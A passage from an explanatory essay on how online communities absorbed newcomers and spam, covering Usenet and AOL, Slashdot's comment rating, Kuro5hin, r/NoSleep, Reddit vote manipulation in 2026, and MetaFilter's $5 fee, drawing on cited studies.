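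In late 1995 a member of the WELL tested Usenet's prejudice against AOL users. She posted a blank message to an unfamiliar newsgroup from an ordinary provider's address, and received offers of help and a few jokes. A week later she posted another from an AOL address, and the same people abused her. This was one trial in one newsgroup, and some of them may have been tired of blank messages, but the result fits other reports. Driscoll quotes a letter to the *Washington Post* from a reader who had seen regulars dismiss AOL's customers as "morons" and "McDonald's clientele". Driscoll sees class prejudice in this, since Delphi and CompuServe users were treated more mildly. One student, about to graduate and lose a university address, asked whether everyone would hate posts from aol.com.

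Usenet's own users had once been the outsiders. According to American Heritage, people on the ARPANET, the military-funded research network that preceded the internet, had sneered at Usenet posts and the addresses they came from.

Smith quotes a more sympathetic explanation from Christopher Vincent, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote in 1995 that the flaming came less from elitism than from fear that Usenet would fall apart. Both motives were probably at work. Blocking a domain punished people for their choice of provider, including customers who had read every FAQ.

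### The green card messages

On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two Arizona lawyers, advertised their services to people entering the US green card lottery, which was free to enter. Someone had posted a religious warning to every newsgroup that January, but the lawyers' was the first advertisement for an outside business to spread so widely. Their program posted it separately to each newsgroup instead of cross-posting it, which would have stored one copy for all the newsgroups and shown it to each reader once. As a result, every server had to store thousands of copies, and readers saw the advertisement again in every newsgroup they opened.

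Grossman puts the number of copies at 10,000, while Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* counts 5,500 newsgroups. At about 1.5 kilobytes each, the copies would total 15 megabytes by the first count or 8 by the second. All of Usenet carried about 40 megabytes a day at the time.

Angry users sent the lawyers Canter and Siegel and their provider an estimated 100 megabytes of complaints, which repeatedly crashed the provider's servers. Users had never scolded anyone on this scale, but it did not deter the lawyers, who wrote a book on how to make money online that went into a second edition.

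The lawyers said they had been online for more than ten years. In their book, they describe Usenet's customs fairly accurately, including reading the FAQ and watching a newsgroup before posting, and then call those customs arrogant. Teaching them the norms would not have helped, because they already knew them. The September routine worked on people who broke rules out of ignorance and wanted to be accepted, but the lawyers needed only a few readers out of millions to pay them.

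### Cancelling posts and cutting off providers

Usenet's software let people withdraw their own posts by sending a cancel message, which travelled from server to server and deleted the original from each one. Since nobody could check who had sent a message, anyone could forge a cancel for somebody else's post. After the green card affair, users including an anonymous one known as Cancelmoose began forging cancels to remove spam.

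The people who cancelled spam on Usenet tried to keep the practice from becoming censorship. They generally ignored what a post said and cancelled it if it had gone to more than about twenty unrelated newsgroups, or many times to the same one. A program could apply this rule because it required only counting. They also published logs of what they removed. The rule did not cover individual rude or irrelevant posts, or spam written differently for every newsgroup.

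The volume of spam grew anyway, from roughly 100,000 posts identified by the cancellers in October 1995 to 275,000 in October 1996. *DON'T SPEW* (Hambridge and Lunde, 1997) reported that server administrators were losing patience with the cancelling programs, which were now generating about as much traffic as the spam. Some users objected to any cancelling by third parties. Cancelmoose proposed a gentler system, NoCeM, which sent out verifiable notices and let each site decide whether to act on them.

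Administrators could also punish a whole provider with the "Usenet Death Penalty", cancelling every post from its customers until it dealt with the spammers among them. They imposed it on UUNET, a very large internet provider, on 1 August 1997, as *Reuters' Spamming Leads to UUNET 'Death Penalty' (1997)* reported. Tech Monitor attributed between a third and a half of Usenet's spam to UUNET, and noted that the block cancelled innocent posts too. Four days later UUNET (1997) announced tighter controls in a press release, and the administrators soon lifted the penalty. Their spokesman credited UUNET's measures but said that some spammers had moved to other providers, according to *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution (1997)*.

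Sometimes the threat was enough, as with Netcom, another provider. InternetNews' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* reported that it went from one of the three largest sources of spam to outside the top twenty in a week. In effect, the penalty made a provider's paying customers supply the pressure from above that had once come from a university administrator. But it depended on other servers co-operating. When the same administrators later threatened the cable provider @Home, AOL and EarthLink did not honour cancels, so their customers would still have seen its posts, according to InternetNews' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home*. @Home would also have needed more than a change of policy to fix the problem.

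In 1998 some of the people who cancelled spam on Usenet paused their work to make internet providers do more. In InternetNews' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs*, one of them compared the effort to trench warfare, in which the line moved a few yards in either direction for years.

### Whether newcomers destroyed Usenet

Fischer told Vice that "a collectivist type anarchy" could not absorb so many people who did not share its outlook. The case of alt.best.of.internet supports him, at least for newsgroups with unusual rules, and so does the volume of messages. By 1997 AOL estimated that its customers were posting 300,000 messages a day, about 300 times the traffic of all Usenet ten years earlier.

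Usenet had been growing fast for years before AOL. Daily traffic rose from about 4 megabytes in 1988 to 40 in 1994, doubling in less than two years on average, though some of that was files rather than conversation. The regulars had also long been predicting Usenet's end. Hardy's *The History of the Net*, a master's thesis finished in September 1993, declares the Net to be both in imminent danger of extinction and immortal. A year later, DeLaney's list of stock Usenet absurdities had an entry for predictions of Usenet's death.

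The earlier years had not been especially civil either. Grossman describes bitter quarrels over the reorganisation of newsgroups in 1986, and Bellovin remembers neo-Nazi posts in the early years and, by the late 1980s, a man from a pro-paedophilia group posting to a newsgroup for parents. Fischer came to distrust his own memories of serious and enlightened discussion, which he put down mostly to "rose-tinting and confirmation bias". He said that people inside an elitist clique often think it is open and welcoming, and that it was better to have everyone involved, "even if a lot of them are idiots".

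Driscoll goes further and treats the episode as Usenet's failure to accommodate a more varied public, which built communities on the web instead. He makes a strong case on the date and the snobbery, but neither point is much evidence of whether discussion got worse. A newsgroup's regulars can be snobbish and still be right that nobody is reading the rules.

Spam seems more responsible than ordinary newcomers for driving regulars away. Grossman wrote that by 1997 very few newsgroups were free of it. People moved to mailing lists to escape it, which newcomers found harder to discover, and some stopped posting because spammers collected addresses from newsgroups. Each departure left fewer regulars to teach newcomers, so spam also made newcomers harder to absorb. Fears about privacy played some part too. One commenter on Jerz's post had quit after seeing how easily anyone could search the archives.

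Bellovin attributes Usenet's eclipse in the late 1990s mainly to people finding conversation more easily on AOL itself, in web chatrooms and later on social networks, and to traffic growing beyond what most sites could carry or users could follow. He counts AOL as a cause because it gave ordinary people somewhere else to go, whereas the usual account blames it for flooding Usenet with newcomers. Usenet still exists, and one commercial provider reported 196 tebibytes of traffic a day in February 2023, but much of that is apparently music and video. Google, whose website had given many people access to Usenet, no longer supports new posts.

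The timing fits Bellovin's explanation better than the legend, because Usenet kept growing for years after AOL connected. Norms may still have collapsed, as the legend claims, even while traffic rose. Nobody seems to have measured conduct in the same newsgroups before and after 1994. One of the first big statistical analyses, by researchers at AT&T, appeared only in 1998, according to AcaWiki's *The dynamics of mass interaction*. Material for a comparison exists, since Google's archive held some 700 million posts covering twenty years, according to Salon (2002).

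### Moderated and open newsgroups

Comparing moderated and open newsgroups would be a good test of the legend, because both faced the same newcomers and spam. The evidence is thin but favours the moderated ones. Grossman, who preferred open newsgroups, conceded that moderation kept irrelevant posts out. In early 1997, members of alt.sex.stories, a newsgroup for erotic fiction, set up a moderated version because scams and automated advertisements were swamping the original. Volunteers kept the moderated version going for about twenty years.

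Newsgroups that found willing moderators probably had more committed members to begin with, so their survival doesn't prove that moderation saved them. Usenet also had no authentication, so a spammer who knew how could forge a moderator's approval. Moderators' workload grew with the number of posts, but the number of moderators usually didn't. Slashdot and Reddit's r/NoSleep later shared that work among ordinary members.

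## Slashdot and Reddit's r/NoSleep: moderation shared with members

Slashdot, a technology news site that Rob Malda and Jeff Bates founded as students in 1997, published comments immediately and had its readers sort them afterwards. Moderated newsgroups relied instead on a few people to read every post before publication. Slashdot's paid editors picked about two dozen news stories a day, and readers discussed each one in a thread beneath it. Anyone could comment, with or without an account.

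### How Slashdot came to rely on its readers

At first Slashdot received only dozens of comments a day, and the staff deleted the annoying ones. When they could no longer keep up, Malda picked about 25 people who could raise or lower a comment's score, mainly to push down spam and deliberate provocation. Soon there were thousands of comments a day, too many for this group to handle, so he gave the same power to 400 more people, whose comments the original group had rated highly. Malda described these changes in *Slashdot Moderation*, which he published under his username (CmdrTaco, 1999).

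Several dozen of the 400 moderators abused their power almost immediately, and Malda took it away from them. He could monitor 25 people but not 400, so he cut the number of points each could use from hundreds to dozens. In a March 1999 notice on Slashdot, he reported removing about 15 people for abuse and limiting scores to between −1 and 5, partly so that others could easily restore a comment that someone had unfairly marked down. By September 1999, almost any regular reader might become a moderator for a few days.

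Slashdot called these people moderators, but they could not remove a comment or ban anyone, so "raters" describes them better.

### How a comment got its score

By 2003 the system worked like this:

1. A comment from a registered member started at 1, and an anonymous one started at 0. A member with a very good record started at 2, and one with a bad record at 0 or −1.
2. Every 30 minutes, the software counted the new comments and gave out tokens in proportion among eligible members. Anyone who had collected enough tokens became a rater, with five points to spend.
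3. A rater spent a point by choosing a label from a menu. Labels such as "Insightful" and "Informative" added one to the comment's score, while "Offtopic" and "Troll" subtracted one. Unspent points expired after three days.
4. Each rating also changed the commenter's "karma", a running measure of that member's record. Karma determined the starting score of the member's later comments and whether the member could become a rater.
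5. Other members looked at randomly selected ratings and marked each one fair or unfair. Slashdot called this metamoderation. The verdicts affected the rater's karma, so someone who rated badly would tend to lose the power.

Readers chose the lowest score they wanted to see. By default, they saw comments that started a thread and scored at least 1, and replies that scored at least 4. The system never deleted anything, and a reader who chose −1 saw every comment.

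Malda designed the eligibility rules to keep power away from people who wanted it too much. Raters needed an account, non-negative karma and an average reading habit, which ruled out both obsessive visitors and people who had happened to read one article that week. Nobody could rate in a discussion where they had commented. Points expired quickly because Malda feared that people would otherwise save them for a subject they had strong opinions about. Slashdot's help page *Moderation and Metamoderation* compared the job to jury duty, since nobody knew when their turn would come and it did not last long.

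The software also excluded the newest few thousand accounts, so newcomers could comment from their first day but had to spend a few weeks reading before they could rate comments and influence what other people saw. In the invented forum, newcomers would soon have cast most of the votes if everyone could vote. Slashdot's rule would have kept most of the votes with the regulars, at least during the waiting period.

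### How fast and how accurate the ratings were

Lampe and Resnick's *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004) analysed Slashdot's logs for June and July 2003, which recorded 489,948 comments and 293,608 ratings. The site then had about a third of a million visitors a day, and a typical story drew 257 comments.

In those two months 24,069 people rated at least one comment, averaging about one rating every five days. The paid staff, who had unlimited points, made only 2.4% of the ratings. Almost a third of the raters posted no comments in that time. On Usenet, enforcing a norm meant posting a rebuke, so people who only read could not do it. Slashdot's rating system let such readers help enforce norms without adding more posts to the discussion.

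The people who checked the ratings judged 92% of them fair. They accepted 94% of ratings that raised a comment's score, but only 77% of those that lowered one. About 2% of raters were "rebels", whose ratings the checkers rejected more often than not. Of the rated comments, 15% were rated both up and down. Most raters seem to have agreed on what a good comment looked like, which suggests that the site still had norms to enforce despite its size. But the checkers came from the same community as the raters and saw each rater's chosen label before judging it, so they may have accepted defensible ratings that they would not have made themselves.

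Speed was a bigger problem. Comments that rose to 4 or 5 took a median of 148 minutes to get there, and more than 40% took longer than 174 minutes, by which time half of a typical story's comments had arrived. Raters pushed bad comments down faster, in a median of 28 minutes. Some of this difference arises because a comment that starts at 1 needs three people to raise it to 4 but only one to lower it to 0.

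Raters also left many mistakes in place. When at least two thirds of the checkers thought a rating unfair, another rater reversed it 34% of the time if it had raised the score and 40% of the time if it had lowered it. Lampe and Resnick's abstract gives a higher figure of about half. Raters were less likely to reverse unfair reductions when the comment's score was lower. They reversed 57% for comments that stood at 4 but only 25% for those at −1, probably because many raters hid low-scoring comments from themselves, as other readers did.

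Late comments fared badly too. Raters judged 59% of the first fifth of the comments on a story and 7% of the last fifth. Lampe and Resnick controlled for length, karma and anonymity, in case the late comments were simply worse, and the gap remained. Among comments that were eventually rated, the early ones waited a median of 22 minutes and the late ones 288, which suggests that raters were paying less attention to late comments. Malda's help page included a reader's tips for improving one's karma, one of which was to post early.

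This made the system harder on good newcomers than on good regulars. A newcomer's comment started one point below that of a member with high karma, or two points below if the newcomer had no account, so it needed more people to notice it. But a newcomer who did badly at least got a label such as "Redundant" as well as a lower score. Lampe and Resnick did not measure whether anyone learned from the labels, and left that for later research.

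### Kuro5hin, where every reader could vote

Some readers disliked that Slashdot's editors still chose the stories. Around New Year 2000, Rusty Foster launched a rival called Kuro5hin (pronounced "corrosion"). *Community* (Foster, 2000) presented it as an attempt at a self-organising community, in which any reader could submit a story and vote on whether to publish other readers' stories. The administrators kept the servers running and corrected some grammar, and readers did nearly everything else.

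Within seven months Kuro5hin had over 4,000 registered users and was serving nearly half a million pages a day. On 23 July 2000 a script began filling the comments and the queue of submitted stories with nonsense, faster than the volunteers could deal with it. Foster took the site offline three days later, and it stayed down for almost two months.

It came back with defences against scripts and a reputation score called Mojo. Denver Stiffs, a basketball site that apparently used the same software, explains how Mojo worked. Members rated each other's comments, and the software averaged the ratings each member received, giving more weight to recent ones. Members with a high average and enough comments became "trusted" and could rate a comment below the normal minimum. Foster had added something like karma, but still had no equivalent of Slashdot's rationed points or its checks on the raters.

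Coding Horror's *A Group Is Its Own Worst Enemy* quotes Dare Obasanjo, a former regular who blamed the site's decline on its democracy. Articles about everyday life are easier to write than technology articles, so members submitted more of them, and the site drifted away from the subject that had drawn its original audience. A steady stream of malicious users drove off many early members. Very few members rated comments. Whenever somebody proposed a fix, someone else would object that it was a technical solution to a social problem.

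Foster then tried restricting who could join. According to an old version of Wikipedia's *Kuro5hin*, which relies largely on posts from the site itself, he closed registration in March 2004 after a user posted a doctored pornographic image of his wife. He planned to require newcomers to have a sponsor among existing members, but dropped the idea and reopened registration in July. In September 2007, after more attacks, he introduced a $5 fee for new accounts. By then, fewer members were voting on stories. A story had once needed a score of 95 to be published, and in December 2006 Foster lowered the requirement from 70 to 40. When the site closed in 2016, Foster wrote in a comment reproduced in *Kuro5hin, RIP* (2016) that it had been over as a live community for years.

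Slashdot's stricter rules about who could vote probably helped against malicious users, but they are probably not the only reason it is still online. It also had paid editors, who kept the stories on technology regardless of what readers wanted to write about, while Kuro5hin had to ask its readers for donations in 2002 to stay open. Slashdot's raters only had to sort comments, whereas Kuro5hin's members had to produce the stories, choose them and police the discussion, and there were never enough people willing to do all three.

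### r/NoSleep on Reddit's default list

Reddit, which began in 2005, also lets every account vote posts and comments up or down. It does not ration votes or have anyone rate the voters. But each subreddit has volunteer moderators who can remove posts and ban people. r/NoSleep, the horror-fiction subreddit whose commenters must treat every story as true, already had both voting and moderators when Reddit sent it a flood of newcomers.

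On 7 May 2014 Reddit added NoSleep to the subreddits that every new account joined automatically. NoSleep had taken four years to gain about 240,000 subscribers, and it doubled that number in less than a month. Newcomers praised the stories, labelled them as fiction, linked to outside sites and voted in ways that the regulars thought wrong.

Kiene and colleagues interviewed 12 members about what happened next, for an average of 47 minutes each. The 12 were four moderators (one of them a founder), three active commenters, four people who mostly read and voted, and one writer who had largely stopped contributing. Most thought the subreddit had come through well. One said it had "gotten bigger but not necessarily worse".

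The researchers drew three explanations from these interviews. One was the moderators, who numbered about a dozen when the flood began and recruited more as it continued. Interviewees who also moderated elsewhere on Reddit said that NoSleep had the strictest rules and the most consistent enforcement that they knew of. The moderators used a private subreddit to draft announcements and agree on how to apply the rules. Enforcing the rules against friendly people was unpleasant, and one moderator said of deleting compliments that "you have to be a real jerk".

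Another explanation was that ordinary members downvoted comments that broke the rules until Reddit's software hid them. They could do this because they largely agreed on what belonged there. When members were asked separately what made a good story, nearly all mentioned style and grammar, and many wanted a strong narrator and an almost believable plot. One woman who never wrote stories or comments said downvoting made a breach disappear as if it had never happened. Downvoting took some of the pressure off the moderators, who did not have to reach every bad comment quickly.

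The remaining explanation was the software. Members could report a comment to the moderators' queue with one click, and a program called AutoModerator caught simple violations automatically. The empty comment box contained a reminder of the rules, so newcomers saw it before they commented. People whose stories broke the rules could edit them and submit them again. The moderators also limited each account to one story every 24 hours, because newcomers had been posting long series of stories to get noticed. This restricted how much of the page any one of them could fill.

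NoSleep's members could handle far more newcomers than the regulars in the invented forum, largely because they spent so little effort on each one. A regular in the invented forum could correct two newcomers a month, while a downvote takes a second and a reminder in the comment box takes no extra work however many people read it.

### What strict enforcement cost r/NoSleep

After the flood of newcomers, the moderators expanded the rule that stories must be believable and explicitly banned supernatural ones, such as those about demons or vampires. The expanded rule gave inexperienced writers clear guidance, but it annoyed established writers who believed they could make a demon plausible. One moderator admitted that the rules had been tightened because of the new subscribers and left longtime subscribers less freedom. The writer who had largely stopped contributing said the rules were the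 reason.

The comments may have changed as well. One member liked the absence of trolls but noticed that people on NoSleep rarely talked about their own experiences the way they did in other subreddits, and she did not find the discussion "very organic". Kiene and colleagues warn that measures that help a community survive a flood of newcomers may not suit it when growth slows, and may be hard to undo.

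They also acknowledge that the interviews may have survivor bias, because the people whom the flood upset most had probably left and they found only one former member to interview. All 12 interviewees had joined by 2013, so none of them arrived in the flood. A newcomer who wrote "nice story", had the comment removed and never returned might have given a different account of how gracefully NoSleep handled the flood.

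### Ten subreddits and 45 million comments

Reddit had put other subreddits on the same list, which gave researchers a natural experiment. The effect of growth is hard to isolate when a community grows because it is good, but here Reddit's staff had chosen when the growth would happen. For *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) collected more than 45 million comments from ten subreddits, including NoSleep, that joined the list in July 2013 or May 2014. They compared the year before the listing with the six months around it and the year after that.

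The average comment's score (upvotes minus downvotes) fell by 0.35 in the six months around the listing, then rose to 0.30 above its original level. The score started at about 4.9 in the baseline subreddit, so the dip was roughly 7%. Lin and colleagues also counted comments containing phrases such as "shitpost" or "stupid post" as a sign of complaints about quality. About 1.2% of comments contained one at first, and that share dropped by about 0.1 percentage points in both later periods.

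In months of heavy moderation, when more than about 10% of a subreddit's comments had been deleted, average scores were 0.61 higher than in other months.

 That association was larger than the dip itself, though heavy moderation made no clear difference to complaints.

*Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2017), a Community Data Science Collective post by the NoSleep researchers, presents these results as support for their explanations, though the results support only some of these. Lin and colleagues measured moderation, but all ten subreddits had the same voting system, so the data cannot show how any of them would have managed without votes. Reddit's staff also chose which subreddits to list, presumably preferring ones that were already well run.

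Scores are a doubtful measure of whether a community has kept its norms, because newcomers vote too. If thousands of people who enjoy jokes arrive, jokes will score well, and the average score will recover even if the regulars are unhappy. Lin and colleagues say they could not separate the votes of old and new members. A score is also a total, so a comment can score higher simply because more people read it. Scores on r/Facepalm, a subreddit of similar size that Reddit had not listed, climbed steadily without any major dip. This suggests that the listing caused the dip, but that some of the later rise would have happened anyway. Heavy moderation might also raise scores without improving what people write, if moderators remove bad comments before they collect more downvotes.

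The complaint rate has a similar weakness, because newcomers do not know what the subreddit used to be like and so have no reason to complain that it has got worse. The evidence from language is harder to dismiss. The subreddit's language did not drift towards that of the rest of Reddit, and newcomers cannot make a subreddit keep to its subject by voting for themselves.

The one lasting change Lin and colleagues found was that commenters concentrated on a smaller share of posts as a subreddit grew. The effect was strongest in subreddits that were small to begin with. Late comments on Slashdot had also received too little attention.

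The ten subreddits also grew in different ways. Subscribers poured into all of them, but at NoSleep the number of people who commented in a given month jumped at once and then rose by only 8% over the following year, while at r/DataIsBeautiful it tripled. Lin and colleagues suggest a simple model:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-p)\,M_t + c$$

Here *M* is the number of people commenting in a month, *p* is the share of them who leave before the next month, and *c* is the number who join each month. *M* settles at *c*/*p*, where arrivals equal departures. If 1,000 people join each month and half of all commenters leave, *M* settles at 2,000. If a listing then raises arrivals to 3,000 a month, *M* rises toward 6,000 and reaches 5,500 within three months. If only a tenth leave each month, *M* starts at 10,000 and the same increase in arrivals moves it toward 30,000, but it is still well short of that a year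 later.

On this model, NoSleep's quick levelling off suggests that many newcomers left soon after arriving. That would have helped protect its norms, because people who leave after one comment do not stay to teach others the wrong habits. Such rapid turnover also fits the worry about survivor bias. The model is only a sketch, however, and Lin and colleagues did not test it.

### Posting the rules in r/science

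It's hard to tell from interviews and before-and-after comparisons which measure had an effect. In an experiment published in 2019, J. Nathan Matias tested one measure by pinning a comment with the community's rules to the top of some discussions in r/science, which had 13 million subscribers. He chose at random which of 2,190 discussions got the comment.

Where the pinned comment appeared, newcomers' comments were just over 8 percentage points more likely to comply with the rules, and newcomers took part 70% more on average. Kraut and Resnick had warned that a prominent list of rules could backfire, but in r/science it did more good than harm. Rajadesingan's finding that newcomers take their cue from the page they see may explain why, since the pinned comment was the first thing on the page.

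The increase in newcomers complicates the result for a community facing a flood. Because newcomers posted 70% more comments, the number that broke the rules fell only if the share that broke them fell by more than two fifths. An 8-point drop is that large only if fewer than about 19% broke the rules to begin with. If the share was higher, r/science's moderators had better-behaved newcomers but more comments to remove. Matias's experiment also covers people who break rules because they don't know them, but spammers, like the green card lawyers on Usenet, already know the rules.

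### Bought votes and planted posts in 2026

By June 2026 Reddit had more than 120 million daily users in over 100,000 active communities, according to Fortune (2026). AI chatbots now quote Reddit when people ask which product to buy, so a well-placed comment can reach far more people than the subreddit's readers. This has given companies a new reason to manipulate votes.

In a post for Reddit's 21st birthday, chief executive Steve Huffman said the site was revoking about 2 million inauthentic votes a day and blocking 23 million views of spam (PPC Land, 2026). The revoked votes amount to one for every 60 daily users. Reddit's updated detection systems were also stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Social Media Today. Huffman's post did not explain how Reddit identifies inauthentic votes, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it misses.

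Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller who charges two cents for an upvote, and estimates that about 20 votes, costing 40 cents, can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. At that price, all 2 million votes revoked each day would have cost their buyers $40,000. Reddit asks for proof that a person runs an account only when it already suspects that the account is automated.

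Buying votes would have been harder on Slashdot than on Reddit, where three votes cost six cents. The average rater in Lampe and Resnick's logs made 13 ratings in two months, which is two or three grants of five points, each lasting three days at most. Such an account could vote on about one day in eight, so getting three friendly votes for a comment on a given evening would have taken around two dozen accounts, each with a history of regular reading and good karma. Rationing would not stop an operator whose AI accounts read every day and write good comments, but each vote would take months of work by an account that the site could then ban.

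Marketers can buy votes, but a planted post can also earn real ones. In 2026 the moderators of r/Biohackers, a subreddit about self-experimentation, described the method to reporters, and TechSpot summarised their account. A marketer posts a vague question that people have strong opinions about, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Members reply and vote because they are interested, and accounts working for the brand mention its product in the replies. These accounts have been "warmed up" with ordinary posts so that their histories look normal, and some belong to real people paid by the companies.

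NoSleep's members could vote down posts that broke the rules because they recognised them on sight. Members of r/Biohackers did not recognise vendors' promotional posts, and their votes helped to spread them. One moderator said that spotting such posts had become a matter of pattern recognition and carried a real risk of punishing people who had done nothing wrong. The moderators eventually banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, the products that vendors were pushing hardest. Both subjects were confined to weekly threads, even for members with honest questions.

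Reddit still depends heavily on such volunteers. Community moderators made more than 52% of all post and comment removals in the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026). A marketer named Ahmed told its reporter that she worked around removals by posting new material at regular intervals, so that an AI would always have something to cite. Some of her customers also avoided other people's moderators by creating and moderating subreddits on their own subjects.

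## MetaFilter: a fee and a waiting period

Slashdot and Reddit let anyone join for free and left members to sort what newcomers wrote. MetaFilter, a group weblog that Matt Haughey started in 1999, had no votes. Members could each post one link a day to the front page and discuss one another's links, and everything appeared in the order it arrived. According to mssv's *The Decline of Metafilter* (2002), the site had about 14,000 registered members in mid-2002 and perhaps ten times as many readers, but only about 20 links went up each day. Many accounts were dormant, but the article attributed the low number mainly to a norm that members should think hard before taking up the time of tens of thousands of people.

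MetaFilter did not score links, so a bad one stayed up unless Haughey deleted it himself. The site therefore depended on newcomers knowing the norm before they posted, and most of his defences applied before a first post.

### From a day's wait to closed registration

At first anyone could register and post. Haughey then made new members wait 24 hours and comment at least three times before posting a link, so they would see which topics started good discussions and how people behaved in them. Pileggi, Morrison and Bruckman report in *Deliberate Barriers to User Participation on MetaFilter* that he also thought these requirements kept spammers away.

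The wait did not reduce the number of people joining. Haughey could not keep up with the work, and his server was struggling. He stopped new registrations for about four months in 2002, then reopened them at 20 people a day when a new server arrived that July. The fee began as a way to skip this queue, and anyone who paid $5 could join at once.

According to MetaFilter's list of discussions about sign-ups, by 29 August a member was asking when Haughey would close registration again, saying that more than 1,500 people had joined in four to six weeks. Twenty a day would have let in 840 at most, so either several hundred people had paid or the member had overcounted. mssv pointed out that these newcomers were unusual because they had waited months for the right to post, so they were more likely to use it, and they knew less about what the regulars considered a good link.

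MetaFilter had closed registration again by November 2002 and kept it closed for most of the next two years. Haughey let in a few people by hand, such as journalists who wanted to reply to something and people who emailed him a sob story. One member counted 40 new accounts between December 2002 and March 2004. Another suggested giving dormant accounts to people who were waiting.

In April 2004 registration opened briefly, again with a limit of 20 a day, and about 140 people joined in two days. One of them recalled waiting until exactly noon to load the page and fill in the form, and later realising that he was about 65 places too late. He guessed that some 80 people had done the same. The daily limit had turned joining into a race that disadvantaged people in distant time zones, and some members asked for a method that overseas applicants could use.

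Pileggi and colleagues identified four months in which registrations jumped. In April 2001 the site had a tie-in with a programming contest called The 5K, and contestants got a MetaFilter account whether they knew it or not. In September 2001 people joined to discuss the 11 September attacks. The jumps in July 2002 and November 2004 both came when Haughey reopened registration. Closing registration had postponed much of the demand, which then arrived all at once. The November 2004 jump was the largest in the site's history, and members later called it the "Great N00b Influx of '04" ("n00b" is slang for a newcomer).

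### The market in accounts

While registration was closed, people began selling MetaFilter accounts on eBay. Haughey saw one member sell an invitation for $100, and it bothered him. On 18 November 2004 he opened registration to anyone who paid $5, and he said he had "killed the black market." The programmer Willison (2004), blogging about the change that day, described the payment as a one-time donation.

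He had removed the reason for a resale market, since no buyer will pay $100 for a new account that the site sells for $5. A closed site whose accounts people want will probably always have such a market. When the social network Ello admitted people only by invitation, sellers auctioned invitations on eBay, as Hatmaker reported in *People are selling invites to Ello on eBay*. More recently, a reporter paid $12 there for a code to join OpenAI's video app Sora 2, according to 404 Media's *People Are Farming and Selling Sora 2 Invite Codes on eBay*. The new account immediately came with four more codes, so a buyer could become a seller within minutes. Invitations limit this trade only if the inviter has something to lose, as on sites that record who vouched for whom.

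A $5 fee limits what a new account can sell for, but not what an old one can. An account with ten years of good comments is worth more than $5 to someone who wants members to trust it, and the buyer also skips the waiting period.

Haughey gave different accounts of what the fee was for. In May 2006 he wrote in the thread *How many people sign up per day?* (c:\awesome, 2006) that he had tired of adding people by hand and introduced the charge "to cover my new hosting fees". Years later he told Pileggi and colleagues that the fee was "mostly a disincentive for spammers and jerks" and that he had never meant it to pay the bills. The earlier explanation seems more reliable about his reasons in 2004, partly because he gave it closer to the time. One long-time member remembered the fee as a way to slow registrations while the server and the moderation caught up, and thought its other benefits were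 accidental. Fees from people who joined on the first day paid for a year of server space.

In the same 2006 thread, Haughey said that 10 to 12 people a day were paying to join, or up to 40 after a news story about the site. The usual rate comes to roughly 300 to 360 a month, which the regulars of the invented forum could easily have taught. The old limit of 20 a day would have allowed about 600 a month, so by then the fee was keeping numbers lower than the limit would have, without a queue.

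Haughey also kept a waiting period. New members can comment at once but must wait a week, and comment three times, before they post to the front page. They must also wait a week before asking a question on Ask MetaFilter, where members give each other advice. After that, members are limited to one front-page post a day, one question a week and one announcement of a personal project a month. In the thread *What made you pay?* (2015), members corrected the common description of the week as a ban on all posting. Haughey's charts in *Post, comments and user number charts* (2006), which he posted as mathowie, show the front-page posts of members who joined after November 2004 running slightly behind their comments.

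### Why people paid

Pileggi and colleagues wanted to know why people would pay $5 to join MetaFilter when Slashdot and similar sites were free. They paid the fee themselves, interviewed 11 members and the founder, read the archives and used a collection of site statistics called Infodumpster. They also asked members what had convinced them to pay, in the section for discussing the site itself.

The question drew 144 replies in a week, 123 of them usable. Two of the researchers sorted the answers by motive, and one answer could count under several. The most common motive was to use Ask MetaFilter, followed by the quality of discussion, though the researchers put quality first in their closing discussion. The third was what they call the need to post, when a particular thread made the reader want to reply. One person had read for years without joining until a post was "so horrible that I had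 to make my disgust known". Others wanted to support the site, to belong or to change the page's background colour to white.

Many respondents had read the site for months or years before they paid, so they probably knew its norms already, like the newcomers in Rajadesingan's study. Anyone can read MetaFilter, including its whole archive, without an account. Because people pay only when they want to write, the fee gives them a reason to read a while longer.

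Pileggi and colleagues also say that the fee probably improved the discussion, but their evidence for that is weak. They rely on members' opinions and the quality of the site when they studied it, and did not compare comments or removals from before and after November 2004. Everyone who answered had paid, so the study has no answers from readers who saw the charge and left. One of the 123 respondents had at first balked at paying because the internet was supposed to be free.

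They also suggest that paying makes members more loyal, citing Aronson and Mills's initiation experiment. But a $5 fee resembles that experiment's mild initiation, which made little difference. The fee more plausibly kept some people out than made members more loyal.

### Why replaceable names cause trouble

A ban does little to stop someone who can register again a minute later, as Curtis found on LambdaMOO. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this harms a community as a whole. Paul Resnick also co-wrote the Slashdot study and the 2012 book of design claims.

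They begin with reports of hoaxes. One woman told an eating-disorder chat group about her illness and an abusive boyfriend. After the members found her out and drove her away, she appeared in a group for survivors of sexual abuse, then in others, and was last heard of claiming to be dying of AIDS. In another case, a girl who said she was 15 joined a group of some 400 parents of premature babies. After the parents discovered the deception, many stopped posting, and the group asked members for information so a coordinator could check that they were real parents. Some newcomers who were honest parents of sick babies found the suspicion off-putting.

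Friedman and Resnick turned this into a game. In every period a population of *M* players forms random pairs, and each player either cooperates or defects. Cooperating might mean giving an honest answer, and defecting might mean wasting someone's time for one's own benefit. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate:

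| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 1 for each | −1 for the first, 2 for the second |
| **First player defects** | 2 for the first, −1 for the second | 0 for each |

At the end of each period a share α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average. Players don't know when they will leave. Everyone can see what every name has done, but not who is using it. If all players always cooperate, the average payoff is 1 per period, and if they all defect it is 0.

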